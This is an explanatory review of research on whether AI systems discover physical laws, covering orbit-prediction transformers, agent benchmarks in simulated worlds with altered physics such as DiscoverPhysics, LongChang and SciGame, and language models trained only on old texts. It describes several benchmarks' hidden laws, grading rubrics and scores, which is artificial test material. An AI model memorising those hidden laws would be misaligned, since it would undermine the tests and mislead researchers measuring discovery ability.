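Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that probing a network by fine-tuning changes it and can destroy the knowledge the probe is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights fixed, and trained only a weighted sum of its internal values to match the force.

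On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the readout's accuracy came from the network's processing of those positions. Fine-tuning had also weakened the internal values that tracked speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass.

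Their evidence that fine-tuning can mislead is convincing. They also found the opposite error, in which fine-tuning makes a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. For a simulated supernova that the original networks predicted badly, the readout had an average error of 140%, but fine-tuning reduced it to 18%. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned the answer from the new labels.

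The explanation for the nonsensical force laws is weaker. A single star mass fits the test on our solar system, where every planet orbits the Sun. But the five formulas in the table came from the larger test, and Vafa and colleagues state that they drew the systems for that test from their usual range of star masses.

A correlation of 0.91 also does not show that the network used Newton's method. It corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in their ellipse-fitting network. Force is a function of position and mass, so a network that represents both fairly well will also represent force approximately, whether or not it uses it. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted is closer to Newton's law than the five formulas are, but it is still not Newton's law, because it adds a complicated sine term to 0.1/r² and neither mass multiplies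 the 1/r² part.

Later work has improved the predictions without settling whether the networks learn gravitation. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer of about the same size on 100,000 orbits. Training it to also estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit, reduced its mean squared error on long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although the results without this extra training varied widely between runs.

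They also fine-tuned nine versions of the network on 25 force values per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The plain version averaged 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training task about how they change, averaged 0.54, equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees. The true force points from the planet to the star, and the network received both positions. This result comes from a single pretraining run, but it suggests that even the improved networks do not readily infer the force from orbits they predict well.

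### What ten million orbits left out

The original network had ten billion positions to learn from, so a data shortage of the ordinary kind can't explain its failure. But the data were incomplete because every training orbit was an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. For a single planet and its star, this agrees exactly with Newton's law. However many of these orbits a network trained on, it could not predict them better by calculating forces than by using Kepler's equation.

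The experiment is therefore poor evidence about the most a learner could extract. A system that searched for short explanations, as Solomonoff induction does, might have settled on one force law over a set of rules about ellipses. The transformer had no such bias toward short explanations, and training on more orbits of the same kind didn't create one. Liu and colleagues' short window did make the force accessible. The network received only two positions at each prediction, but it had already trained on many complete orbits.

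The two methods could differ in accuracy on more varied data. Three bodies of similar mass that pull on one another do not generally move on ellipses, so a network that only fitted ellipses would predict their motion badly, while Newton's law would still apply. None of these experiments trained a transformer on such systems. Even the tests with several planets in Christou and colleagues' study combined independent orbits around one star.

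## Language-model agents in simulated worlds with altered physics

The networks that predicted orbits had to learn from data that people had chosen. A language-model agent, a language model that can use software tools over many steps, can run its own experiments. Since 2025, several research groups have placed such agents in simulated worlds and asked them to work out each world's physical laws.

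Most of these worlds have laws that differ from ours, because a model that outputs an inverse-square law of gravity may be recalling it from training. LLM-SRBench uses rearranged and invented equations for the same reason. If gravity in the simulation weakens as 1/r, or reverses direction every few seconds, the recalled law is wrong and the agent has to work out the law from its observations.

Experiments also supply information that recordings may lack. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, notes that passive observation typically can't identify a model with hidden variables, while an intervention can separate explanations that fit the same recording. A learner that chooses its observations can also need far fewer of them. Suppose an extra drag force acts on a ball above some unknown speed, and the learner wants to locate that speed to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it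 always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves that range, as in the earlier argument about single bits, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If it tests speeds at random, the gap around the threshold after n tests averages 2/(n + 2) of the range, so it needs about 2,000 tests.

### One session of DiscoverPhysics

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds of moving particles and published 11 of them. In one, particles attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. In another, called the "oscillator", the force repeatedly switches between attraction and repulsion. Others contain invisible particles, a preferred direction in space or a hidden extra dimension.

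Each session begins with a prompt containing instructions to find the world's physical laws and a warning that they may differ from ours. The prompt includes directions for requesting an experiment but no information about the forces. In the simplest worlds, one particle stays fixed at the origin. The agent chooses where the other particle starts, how fast it moves and when to measure it. The agent also sets one number for each particle, without being told that the first controls the strength of the pull and the second acts as a mass.

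The simulator calculates the motion under the hidden law and returns the positions and velocities. In the main tests, it adds random errors to the positions, set at 5% of the variation in the test particles' motion. The agent can then request more experiments, or propose a law with adjustable constants and have a program fit them to the data so far. The agent has up to 16 rounds.

At the end, the agent submits a Python function that calculates the motion and a short written explanation. Wiemann and colleagues test the function on new particles, this time without noise. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a rubric written by experts. An attempt passes if its squared error is below 10% of the variation in the test particles' motion and its explanation scores at least 9 out of 10.

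Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the oscillator world show that finding the right law can depend on when the agent measures. In this world the strength of the pull varies as cos(ωt + φ), where t is time and ω and φ are constants. In the first attempt, the agent noticed that the velocities oscillated, so it measured over much longer times, proposed a force that changes with time, and submitted the right law in the fourth round. The second attempt used the same setup with a different random seed. The agent saw what looked like a steady 1/r force at short times, then measured at even shorter ones. The pull hardly changes over such short times, so the new data also fit the wrong law. The agent became confident and submitted that law in the fifth round, with 11 rounds unused.

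Some laws could be found from very little data. In the 1/r world, Claude Opus 4.7 found the right law from 14 noisy trajectories. It also gave the law's constant as 1/(2π), or 0.159, the textbook value for gravity in two dimensions. The automatic fitting step used only four of the trajectories and changed the constant to 0.191, which is 20% too large, though the attempt still passed. The agent's constant was more accurate because it came from theory the agent already knew.

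### What the agents found and missed

Wiemann and colleagues gave each of 11 models five attempts at every world. The table shows seven of the models. The prediction error is the squared error divided by the variation in the motion, so a value above 1 means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average position.

| Model | Explanation score (out of 1) | Prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five |
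|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed in more worlds because its explanations were more often right. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then refine its constants. In a world where the force weakens unusually slowly with distance, Qwen3.5 submitted an ordinary inverse-square law. Its predictions were good enough to pass, but its explanation scored only 5 out of 10.

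The strongest models failed mainly in worlds with hidden structure. In the "dark matter" world, the agent controls five probes among 20 visible particles, while ten invisible ones also pull on the probes. To find the law, the agent has to notice that the visible particles alone can't explain the probes' motion and then propose a source that doesn't appear in the measurements. Another world contains three kinds of background particle, one of which repels, and the agent isn't told which particles are of which kind.

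The extra-dimension world is difficult instead because the force weakens differently at short and long distances. In a flat, two-dimensional world, a force weakens as 1/r, by the same spreading argument that gives 1/r² in three dimensions. If there is also a small third dimension, the force weakens as 1/r² at distances much shorter than the size of that dimension. An agent that only places its particles far apart will find a 1/r law that fits all its data. It needs measurements at both ranges to discover that this law is incomplete.

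Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation, as in the second oscillator attempt. But GPT-5.5 more often failed because its hypotheses never included the right kind of law, and more data of the same sort would not have fixed that.

The effect of noise depended on how much each experiment recorded. Explanation scores collapsed above 20% noise in a world with two particles, but Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well at 50% noise in a world with 26. It had planned long, repeated runs to average out the noise.

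Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the worlds by hand. Most of the worlds are based on ideas that physicists have already written about, including dark matter, the ether and extra dimensions. A model that has read about these ideas starts with a good list of candidates, so when it passes, it has often picked the right one and tested it.

### Altered textbook laws and worlds with several rules

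Two earlier benchmarks set a narrower task. NewtonBench (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each built by altering a known law. According to Wiemann and colleagues, leading models solved about 30% of its complex tasks, and even slight noise cut their performance roughly in half. PhysGym (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) has 97 problems and varies how much prior knowledge the model can use, which separates the effect of that knowledge from discovery. Both benchmarks give the agent the relevant variables, so in terms of the four levels, they test whether it can find an equation relating them. The harder DiscoverPhysics worlds also require it to find the variables.

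ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, tested a language-model system in simulated worlds where several unfamiliar rules operate at once. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the system, Albert, in which one copy of a language model explores, another proposes several hypotheses, a third picks the hypothesis to test and a fourth carries out the experiment. Albert worked in five worlds, each with about five rules and three to six simulated instruments, and could run for up to 24 hours.

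Albert's success varied greatly by field. In the chemistry world, it found all five rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world about cause and effect, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds, and some of these rules were not found by any model.

The scoring was generous because ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules. A theory with five correct rules and ten false ones would have scored full marks. ARIA has kept the rules secret to stop future models from learning them, which also prevents outsiders from judging how strange the rules were. The results are reasonable evidence that current agents can find some unfamiliar rules by experiment, but they don't show how often an agent's theory as a whole was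 right.

### Agents with no warning

All these agents knew that there was something to discover, but those in Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, did not. The researchers built LongChang, a simulated glass room with balls, boxes and coloured tiles, and told each agent only to "Explore freely and report what you learn." The agent could push, throw, hold and move objects for up to 100 turns, and could design its own equipment, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

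The room had 15 versions, one with ordinary physics and 14 with one altered law each. In one version, a body of mass m fell with acceleration proportional to 1/√m, so quadrupling the mass halved the acceleration. In others, gravity strengthened and weakened every six seconds, balls swapped colours when they touched, or nothing could move faster than a fixed speed.

A second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each report identified the whole law, including when and to what it applies, and whether the recorded experiments supported the report's claims. A report counted as a discovery only if it met both criteria. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 explorations of the altered rooms (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none.

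The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the rest is smaller than it appears from these figures. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of its explorations, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. The test also required reports to give the complete law. In one room, red balls attract each other with an inverse-square force. In one report, GPT-6 Astra established that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance, so the report didn't count. This room is the closest to the falling-apple claim, where the force's dependence on distance is also the missing piece.

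Noticing an anomaly was often the first obstacle. In one room, a constant force pushes the red ball north, but any push or throw pauses that force for ten seconds. When the ball unexpectedly began to move, GPT-6 Astra postponed the test it had planned, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan. It averaged only about 11 turns per exploration.

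GPT-6 Astra could also design decisive tests. After a red ball and a blue ball changed colours in two successive collisions, two explanations were possible: the balls swapped colours, or each ball independently flipped between red and blue. The model then collided two red balls, which would both stay red under the first explanation and both turn blue under the second. Both stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation.

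Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra:

| Condition | Discoveries | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 16.7% | 39.3 |
| Told that laws might be altered, with a clue about the room | 28.6% | 30.9 |
| No tool building | 4.8% | 38.7 |

These percentages correspond to 7, 12 and 2 discoveries, each out of 42 explorations, so chance could account for much of the differences. But even with a warning and a specific clue, more than 70% of the explorations produced no discovery. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because GPT-6 Astra still stopped after about 40. It also made no discoveries in three new rooms that the researchers' system created by modifying or combining earlier laws.

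The ordinary room tested whether models would make the opposite mistake and claim altered laws that weren't there. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36.1%) because they claimed such laws or explained ordinary physics without enough support. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled farther on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's reports on this room.

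### What choosing experiments is worth

DiscoverPhysics has a mode in which the simulator picks the particles' starting conditions at random and the agent only analyses the results. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose the conditions themselves, while the open models did about equally well either way. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving as the round limit rose from 2 to 16. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations at 2, 4 and 8 rounds, but its explanations and pass rate hardly improved after 4.

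Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, measured a much larger effect with an agent that chooses experiments more systematically. Their agent keeps six rival models of the world, each with equations that a computer can run. Before every experiment, it records each model's predictions and picks an experiment on which they differ most. It then revises the models that failed and checks the revisions against all the earlier data.

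With this method, GPT-5.5 passed 56.4% of the DiscoverPhysics worlds in one attempt, compared with 7.3% for an ordinary GPT-5.5 agent in the same study. The original study reported 21.7% for GPT-5.5, so the set-ups evidently differ and scores are comparable only within each study. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the chosen experiments with random ones, the average explanation score fell from 75% to 47% and the prediction error rose almost 400-fold. Replacing the equations with hypotheses in ordinary prose reduced the explanation score nearly as much, to 48%. This makes sense because an agent can't tell where its theories disagree most unless they make precise predictions.

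Notes from earlier experiments can also help. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned records of past attempts into short lists of strategies and common mistakes. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another. The past attempts took place in the same worlds, so the notes may have given the model part of the answer as well as better strategies.

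*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. The researchers collected 20 classic scientific relations and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026, and made an altered version of each. The agents worked under three conditions: no observations, four observations the researchers selected, or experiments the agents chose one at a time until they were confident enough to answer. The simulators had no noise.

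The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results when it had to find the formula without being given any candidates. The first figure in each cell is the share of formulas that predicted every hidden test case within a set tolerance. The second is the share that also matched the true formula exactly.

| Relation | No observations | Four selected observations | Experiments the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
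| Classic | 56.7% / 36.7% | 100% / 66.7% | 100% / 63.3% |
| Classic, altered | 0% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 95.0% / 1.7% |
| Recent | 23.6% / 0% | 90.3% / 20.8% | 100% / 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | 0% / 0% | 41.7% / 9.7% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

For the altered relations, GPT-6 Astra predicted far better when it ran its own experiments. But there was no limit on how many observations it could make, and in one case it made 485. The table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing experiments from the benefit of having more data.

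With the same small number of observations, agents appeared to do worse when they chose the observations themselves. After eight observations of the altered recent relations, GPT-6 Astra predicted within tolerance in 65.3% of cases when the researchers had selected the observations and in 30.6% when it had chosen them. Part of this gap comes from how Zhao and colleagues scored the agents. An agent given selected observations had to answer after the eighth, while an agent that chose its own got credit only if it had already decided to stop by then, so one that had the right formula but continued checking counted as a failure.

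This result doesn't contradict the ones from DiscoverPhysics, which compared the agent's choices with random placement rather than, as here, with a design by researchers who knew what the experiment was about. An agent's choices can be better than random ones and still worse than an expert's, particularly in the first few experiments, when it has little information about what to look for.

Weaker models could do worse when they chose their own observations, even with no limit on the number. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted 63.9% of the unaltered recent relations within tolerance when given four selected observations, but only 26.4% when it ran its own experiments. Stopping too early doesn't seem to be the main cause, since across the five GPT models tested, failed runs averaged between 7 and 20 observations and successful ones only 1.3 to 2.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents had more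 trouble inferring the right relation than collecting enough evidence. Some models may also have struggled with the procedure. Qwen3.6 Plus succeeded on only 1.7% of the unaltered classic relations when it ran its own experiments, even when it had two candidate formulas, one of which was correct.

The number of observations needed depended heavily on how much the agent already knew. In one version of the test, the agent received the original formula g and the altered formula g′ combined as

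G = (1 − s)g + sg′

where s is 0 if the original is true and 1 if the altered one is. A single measurement y at any point where the two differ gives the answer, because s = (y − g)/(g′ − g). GPT-6 Astra solved more than 95% of the recent relations in this form after one observation. Without candidates, successful agents most often needed three to six observations for unaltered recent relations, and between 9 and 64 for altered ones.

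### When familiar physics misleads

With no observations in SciGame's two-formula test, GPT-6 Astra gave the correct formula for 98.3% of the unaltered classic relations and none of the altered ones, so it almost always assumed that the familiar law held. With four observations, it was right every time for both kinds of relation. Under Bayes' rule, a noise-free measurement that contradicts the familiar law reduces that law's probability to zero, however strong the prior in its favor.

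Other models updated less readily. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in 95.0% of the unaltered cases but only 45.0% of the altered ones, although it had available the correct formula and four observations that ruled out the other one. Ríos-García and colleagues found the same tendency in a wider study of agents' reasoning. According to Wiemann and colleagues, agents in that study ignored evidence in 68% of the records examined and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

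Even GPT-6 Astra struggled when it had to invent the alternative itself. Its formulas for the altered classic relations predicted within tolerance in 95.0% of cases but were exactly right in only 1.7%, or one case in 60. Zhao and colleagues found that powerful models often fitted polynomials instead of reasoning from physical intuition. The hidden test cases came from the same ranges as the experiments, where a good polynomial can imitate many other formulas. The polynomial would usually fail outside those ranges, so accurate predictions within them don't amount to finding the law.

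Murphy's agent made a similar mistake in chemistry. It had to find how seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity, affect the speed of a reaction. After 15 experiments, it correctly found the standard law for enzymes, in which the speed is proportional to C/(K + C), where C is a concentration and K a constant. In another simulated reaction, the speed was proportional to a simple power of C. After 15 experiments, the agent proposed Cⁿ/(Kⁿ + Cⁿ), which closely resembles the enzyme law, and its predictions were too inaccurate to pass. Another program that fitted a power of each quantity passed easily but failed badly on a more complicated reaction.

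Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse than other models in the DiscoverPhysics world where the force follows a plain inverse-square law (1/r²). Particles in that world move in a plane, and textbook theory predicts a 1/r force in two dimensions. That theory helped Claude Opus 4.7 in the 1/r world, but it may have misled both models in this one.

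## Language models trained only on old texts

The agents in simulated worlds had all been trained on modern physics, so researchers had to alter the laws of those worlds to rule out recall. Another way to rule it out is to train a language model only on texts older than a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi. A developer would train a system on what people knew up to 1911, and the system would pass if it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

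According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis offered this "Einstein Test" as an indicator of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Bursa's *Google DeepMind* reports that he thought human-like reasoning was five to eight years away.

### The evidence in 1911

A system taking the test would have centuries of physics to read, but very few observations that favoured Einstein over Newton. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reviews them in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which precessed 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy was less than one ten-millionth of the angle it covered. Astronomers attributed the discrepancy to an undiscovered planet, which they named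 Vulcan.

General relativity gives the extra turn per orbit, in radians, as

6πGM/[a(1 − e²)c²]

where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the size and stretch of the ellipse. For Mercury this is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.104 arcseconds, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits. Nobody can adjust a constant in the formula to fit Mercury, so the agreement is strong evidence for the theory.

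A learner could use that evidence only after it had the theory, and simpler explanations also fitted it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016 would produce the same turn. That change would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, which astronomers had ruled out by 1911.

Another clue was that all objects fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on could have been different quantities. By Einstein's time, Loránd Eötvös had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion. A Newtonian could set the two equal, so this result did not contradict Newton. Einstein used this equality as the basis for his principle that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable, which he illustrated with a closed lift accelerating through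 empty space.

The main reason for a new theory of gravity was that Newton's conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity no influence travels faster than light.

The 1911 cutoff leaves much of Einstein's own progress in the training texts. He had the idea about acceleration in 1907 and published it in a review soon afterwards. In 1911 he used it to calculate how far the Sun bends starlight, and got about half the correct value because he had not yet included the curvature of space. What remained was to find the equations

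Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

in which the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes matter and energy. As Zahavy recounts, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close in 1913. They gave up the right approach because they wrongly concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and the correction took two more years. A system that passed Hassabis's test would therefore have finished a theory that Einstein had already begun, which is impressive but easier than starting one.

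### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, used an earlier cutoff. He trained Machina Mirabilis (2026), a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Zhang (2026) describes the outcome in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Science and Technology Daily article based on reporting in *Nature*.

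Hla gave the model physical facts such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, so the most energy an electron can carry away is

K = hf − W

where h is a constant, f is the frequency of the light and W is the energy needed to escape the metal. The model once answered that the light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. Hla also described the accelerating lift. The model occasionally gave other interesting answers, but it mostly failed, and Zhang reports that it tended to imitate the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

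The answer about pulses comes close to Einstein's idea, but it lacks the equation's link between a pulse's energy and the light's frequency. It also may not be a discovery, since nineteenth-century books discuss at length Newton's argument that light consists of particles. The lift prompt already contained the thought experiment that Einstein had to invent.

Modern physics could also have reached the model through its later training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested Hla's model under the name GPT-1900 in *A Language Model from 1913*. They noted that Hla had taught it to follow instructions using answers that a modern language model wrote freely.

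This model is too weak for its failure to be informative about language models in general. Luo and colleagues tested the version without instruction training on two sets of multiple-choice questions in grade-school science. It scored 23.9% on the harder set, no better than guessing, and 36.7% on the easier set. Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size trained on modern text, scored 51.6% and 77.4%. A model that does so poorly on school science would not be expected to invent relativity. The experiment shows that a small model can produce an apt phrase about an unfamiliar effect, but it provides almost no evidence about what a model with a good grasp of nineteenth-century physics would do.

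### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a much larger model, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because American copyright on earlier works has expired.

talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because newspapers and books had discussed general relativity for over a decade by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions instead, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

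To measure the effect of training on old text, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. talkie did about as well as this model on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but clearly worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. They suspect that the rest comes partly from the subjects that old texts cover and partly from bad transcription. In a separate experiment, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books performed 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

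They also showed talkie a few examples of Python, a programming language invented about sixty years after the model's cutoff, and gave it 100 attempts at each programming problem in a set. It solved only a small share, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is generalisation from very little data, but it is far from producing a new physical theory.

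### How later facts get in

When someone asked talkie who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed the name, since Roosevelt was then governor of New York, but not the laws. talkie had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

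Some of the collected documents had the wrong dates, and others were old works with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues had tried to catch both with a classifier that filters out documents whose n-grams (short runs of words) look too modern, but some evidently got through. They did not use modern AI systems to transcribe pages because these systems, though more accurate, sometimes insert modern facts. However, they used two Claude models to train talkie's conversational style, and an earlier version answered in bulleted lists after that training.

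Luo and colleagues tried to close more of these gaps in TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913. During instruction training, each answer could use only words from an old passage, plus common function words such as "the". Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 still leaked into the model. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals and other series that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue. This error is especially serious for a test of physics. *Nature* began in 1869, so a filter that relied on the starting year would admit its reports on the 1919 eclipse that confirmed general relativity.

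One way to look for leaks is to measure how surprising a model finds a sentence about a later event:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the sentence)/(length in bytes)

talkie's surprise at historical events rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s. This is encouraging, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, shows why the measure is hard to interpret. That model's surprise began to rise before its 1840 cutoff, because the court chronicles that dominate its later texts stop at 1820. Surprise also rose in models whose texts continued past 1840, including one that had trained on the test material itself.

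Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models directly about 1,744 events. An answer counts in the table if it contained correct information that was not in the question, even if the year was wrong.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Ratio of later to earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
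| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the share of later events that were in the training text, assuming that a model recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents. A leak of this size may be harmless for a historian studying Victorian opinions, but a single textbook chapter on curved space could invalidate Hassabis's test.

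Larger models would be better at physics, but they would also recall more of what leaked. In April, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text were available, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Most others are far smaller. For example, *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 340-million-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff that cost about $80.

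### Disguising the discovery

One way to test a stronger model is to take a modern one and try to keep it from using knowledge from after a chosen date. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, telling the model to pretend the year is 1911 does not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguise landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles, without the field's usual terms, and ask a model to reconstruct the solution. This makes recall harder, but relativity may be too famous for the disguise to work. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model received pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium physicists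 once thought carried light.

With the original names, the model was right 87% of the time over five episodes. Replacing the names cut accuracy to 48%, about what guessing would give. The model still got relativity right every time, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

Memory doesn't explain the whole effect of the names. Two of the five episodes were invented as controls, and accuracy fell on those too, from 83% to 25%. The names apparently helped the model understand the problem as well as remember the answer. A disguised test can therefore be unfairly easy if it leaves in a formula that gives away the answer, or unfairly hard if it removes words that anyone would need to understand the question.

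### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy thinks language models would fail at Einstein's task even with better training data. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, such as calculating an orbit from the law of gravity. Induction derives a rule from many examples. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump from experience to new axioms.

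Zahavy's argument against induction starts from the success of Newton's theory. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, so its training would not have pushed it towards a different account of space and time. A system designed to find short descriptions would have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan to Newton's theory, because curved geometry makes physics more complicated before it makes it simpler. Deduction can't help either, since it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy concludes that Einstein found his axioms by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that systems which only read have no such experience. He suggests giving them interactive simulations in which they could try things such as cutting a lift's cable.

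The argument about prediction errors leaves out the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity, which was in the texts but not in the observations. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find this contradiction and says only that it could not find the right axioms to resolve it. His point about short descriptions applies to a search that abandons a theory as soon as it becomes more complicated. Solomonoff induction would compare the finished theories, without penalizing the winner for failed drafts along the way. A practical system could also keep improving an awkward draft, as Einstein did.

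The claim that a physical sensation was necessary depends largely on Einstein's recollections of how he thought. The lift argument can be stated in a few sentences about falling objects and a rising floor, and a reader can follow it without having been in a falling lift. Having a body may still make the argument easier to invent, but one physicist's memories can't establish that it is necessary.

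Recent models also do things that fit Peirce's definition of abduction. When a ball started moving unexpectedly in the altered-physics worlds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a cause and tested it. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) reports that a newer model can research open questions in history from start to finish, forming its own hypotheses. These explanations mostly use concepts that people already had. Zahavy's claim is more defensible if it concerns only new fundamental concepts, and no model trained on old texts has yet provided a counterexample.

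Hassabis's test would not settle that narrower claim. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and the most important of these was in print before 1911. A test of the jump itself would need training texts only from before 1907 and prompts that do not mention a lift.

### New concepts in mathematics

The best evidence against Zahavy comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned gravitation, called the result a real conceptual advance. Zhang reports him saying that the system introduced small new abstractions rather than succeeding by brute force. He added that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein connected things that seemed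 unrelated.

Larger results followed. Humphries lists a September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A few days later, Anthropic posted a solution to the VP versus VNP problem, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. A computer has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but in late November human experts did not yet understand it, so it was too early to say how many new concepts it contained.

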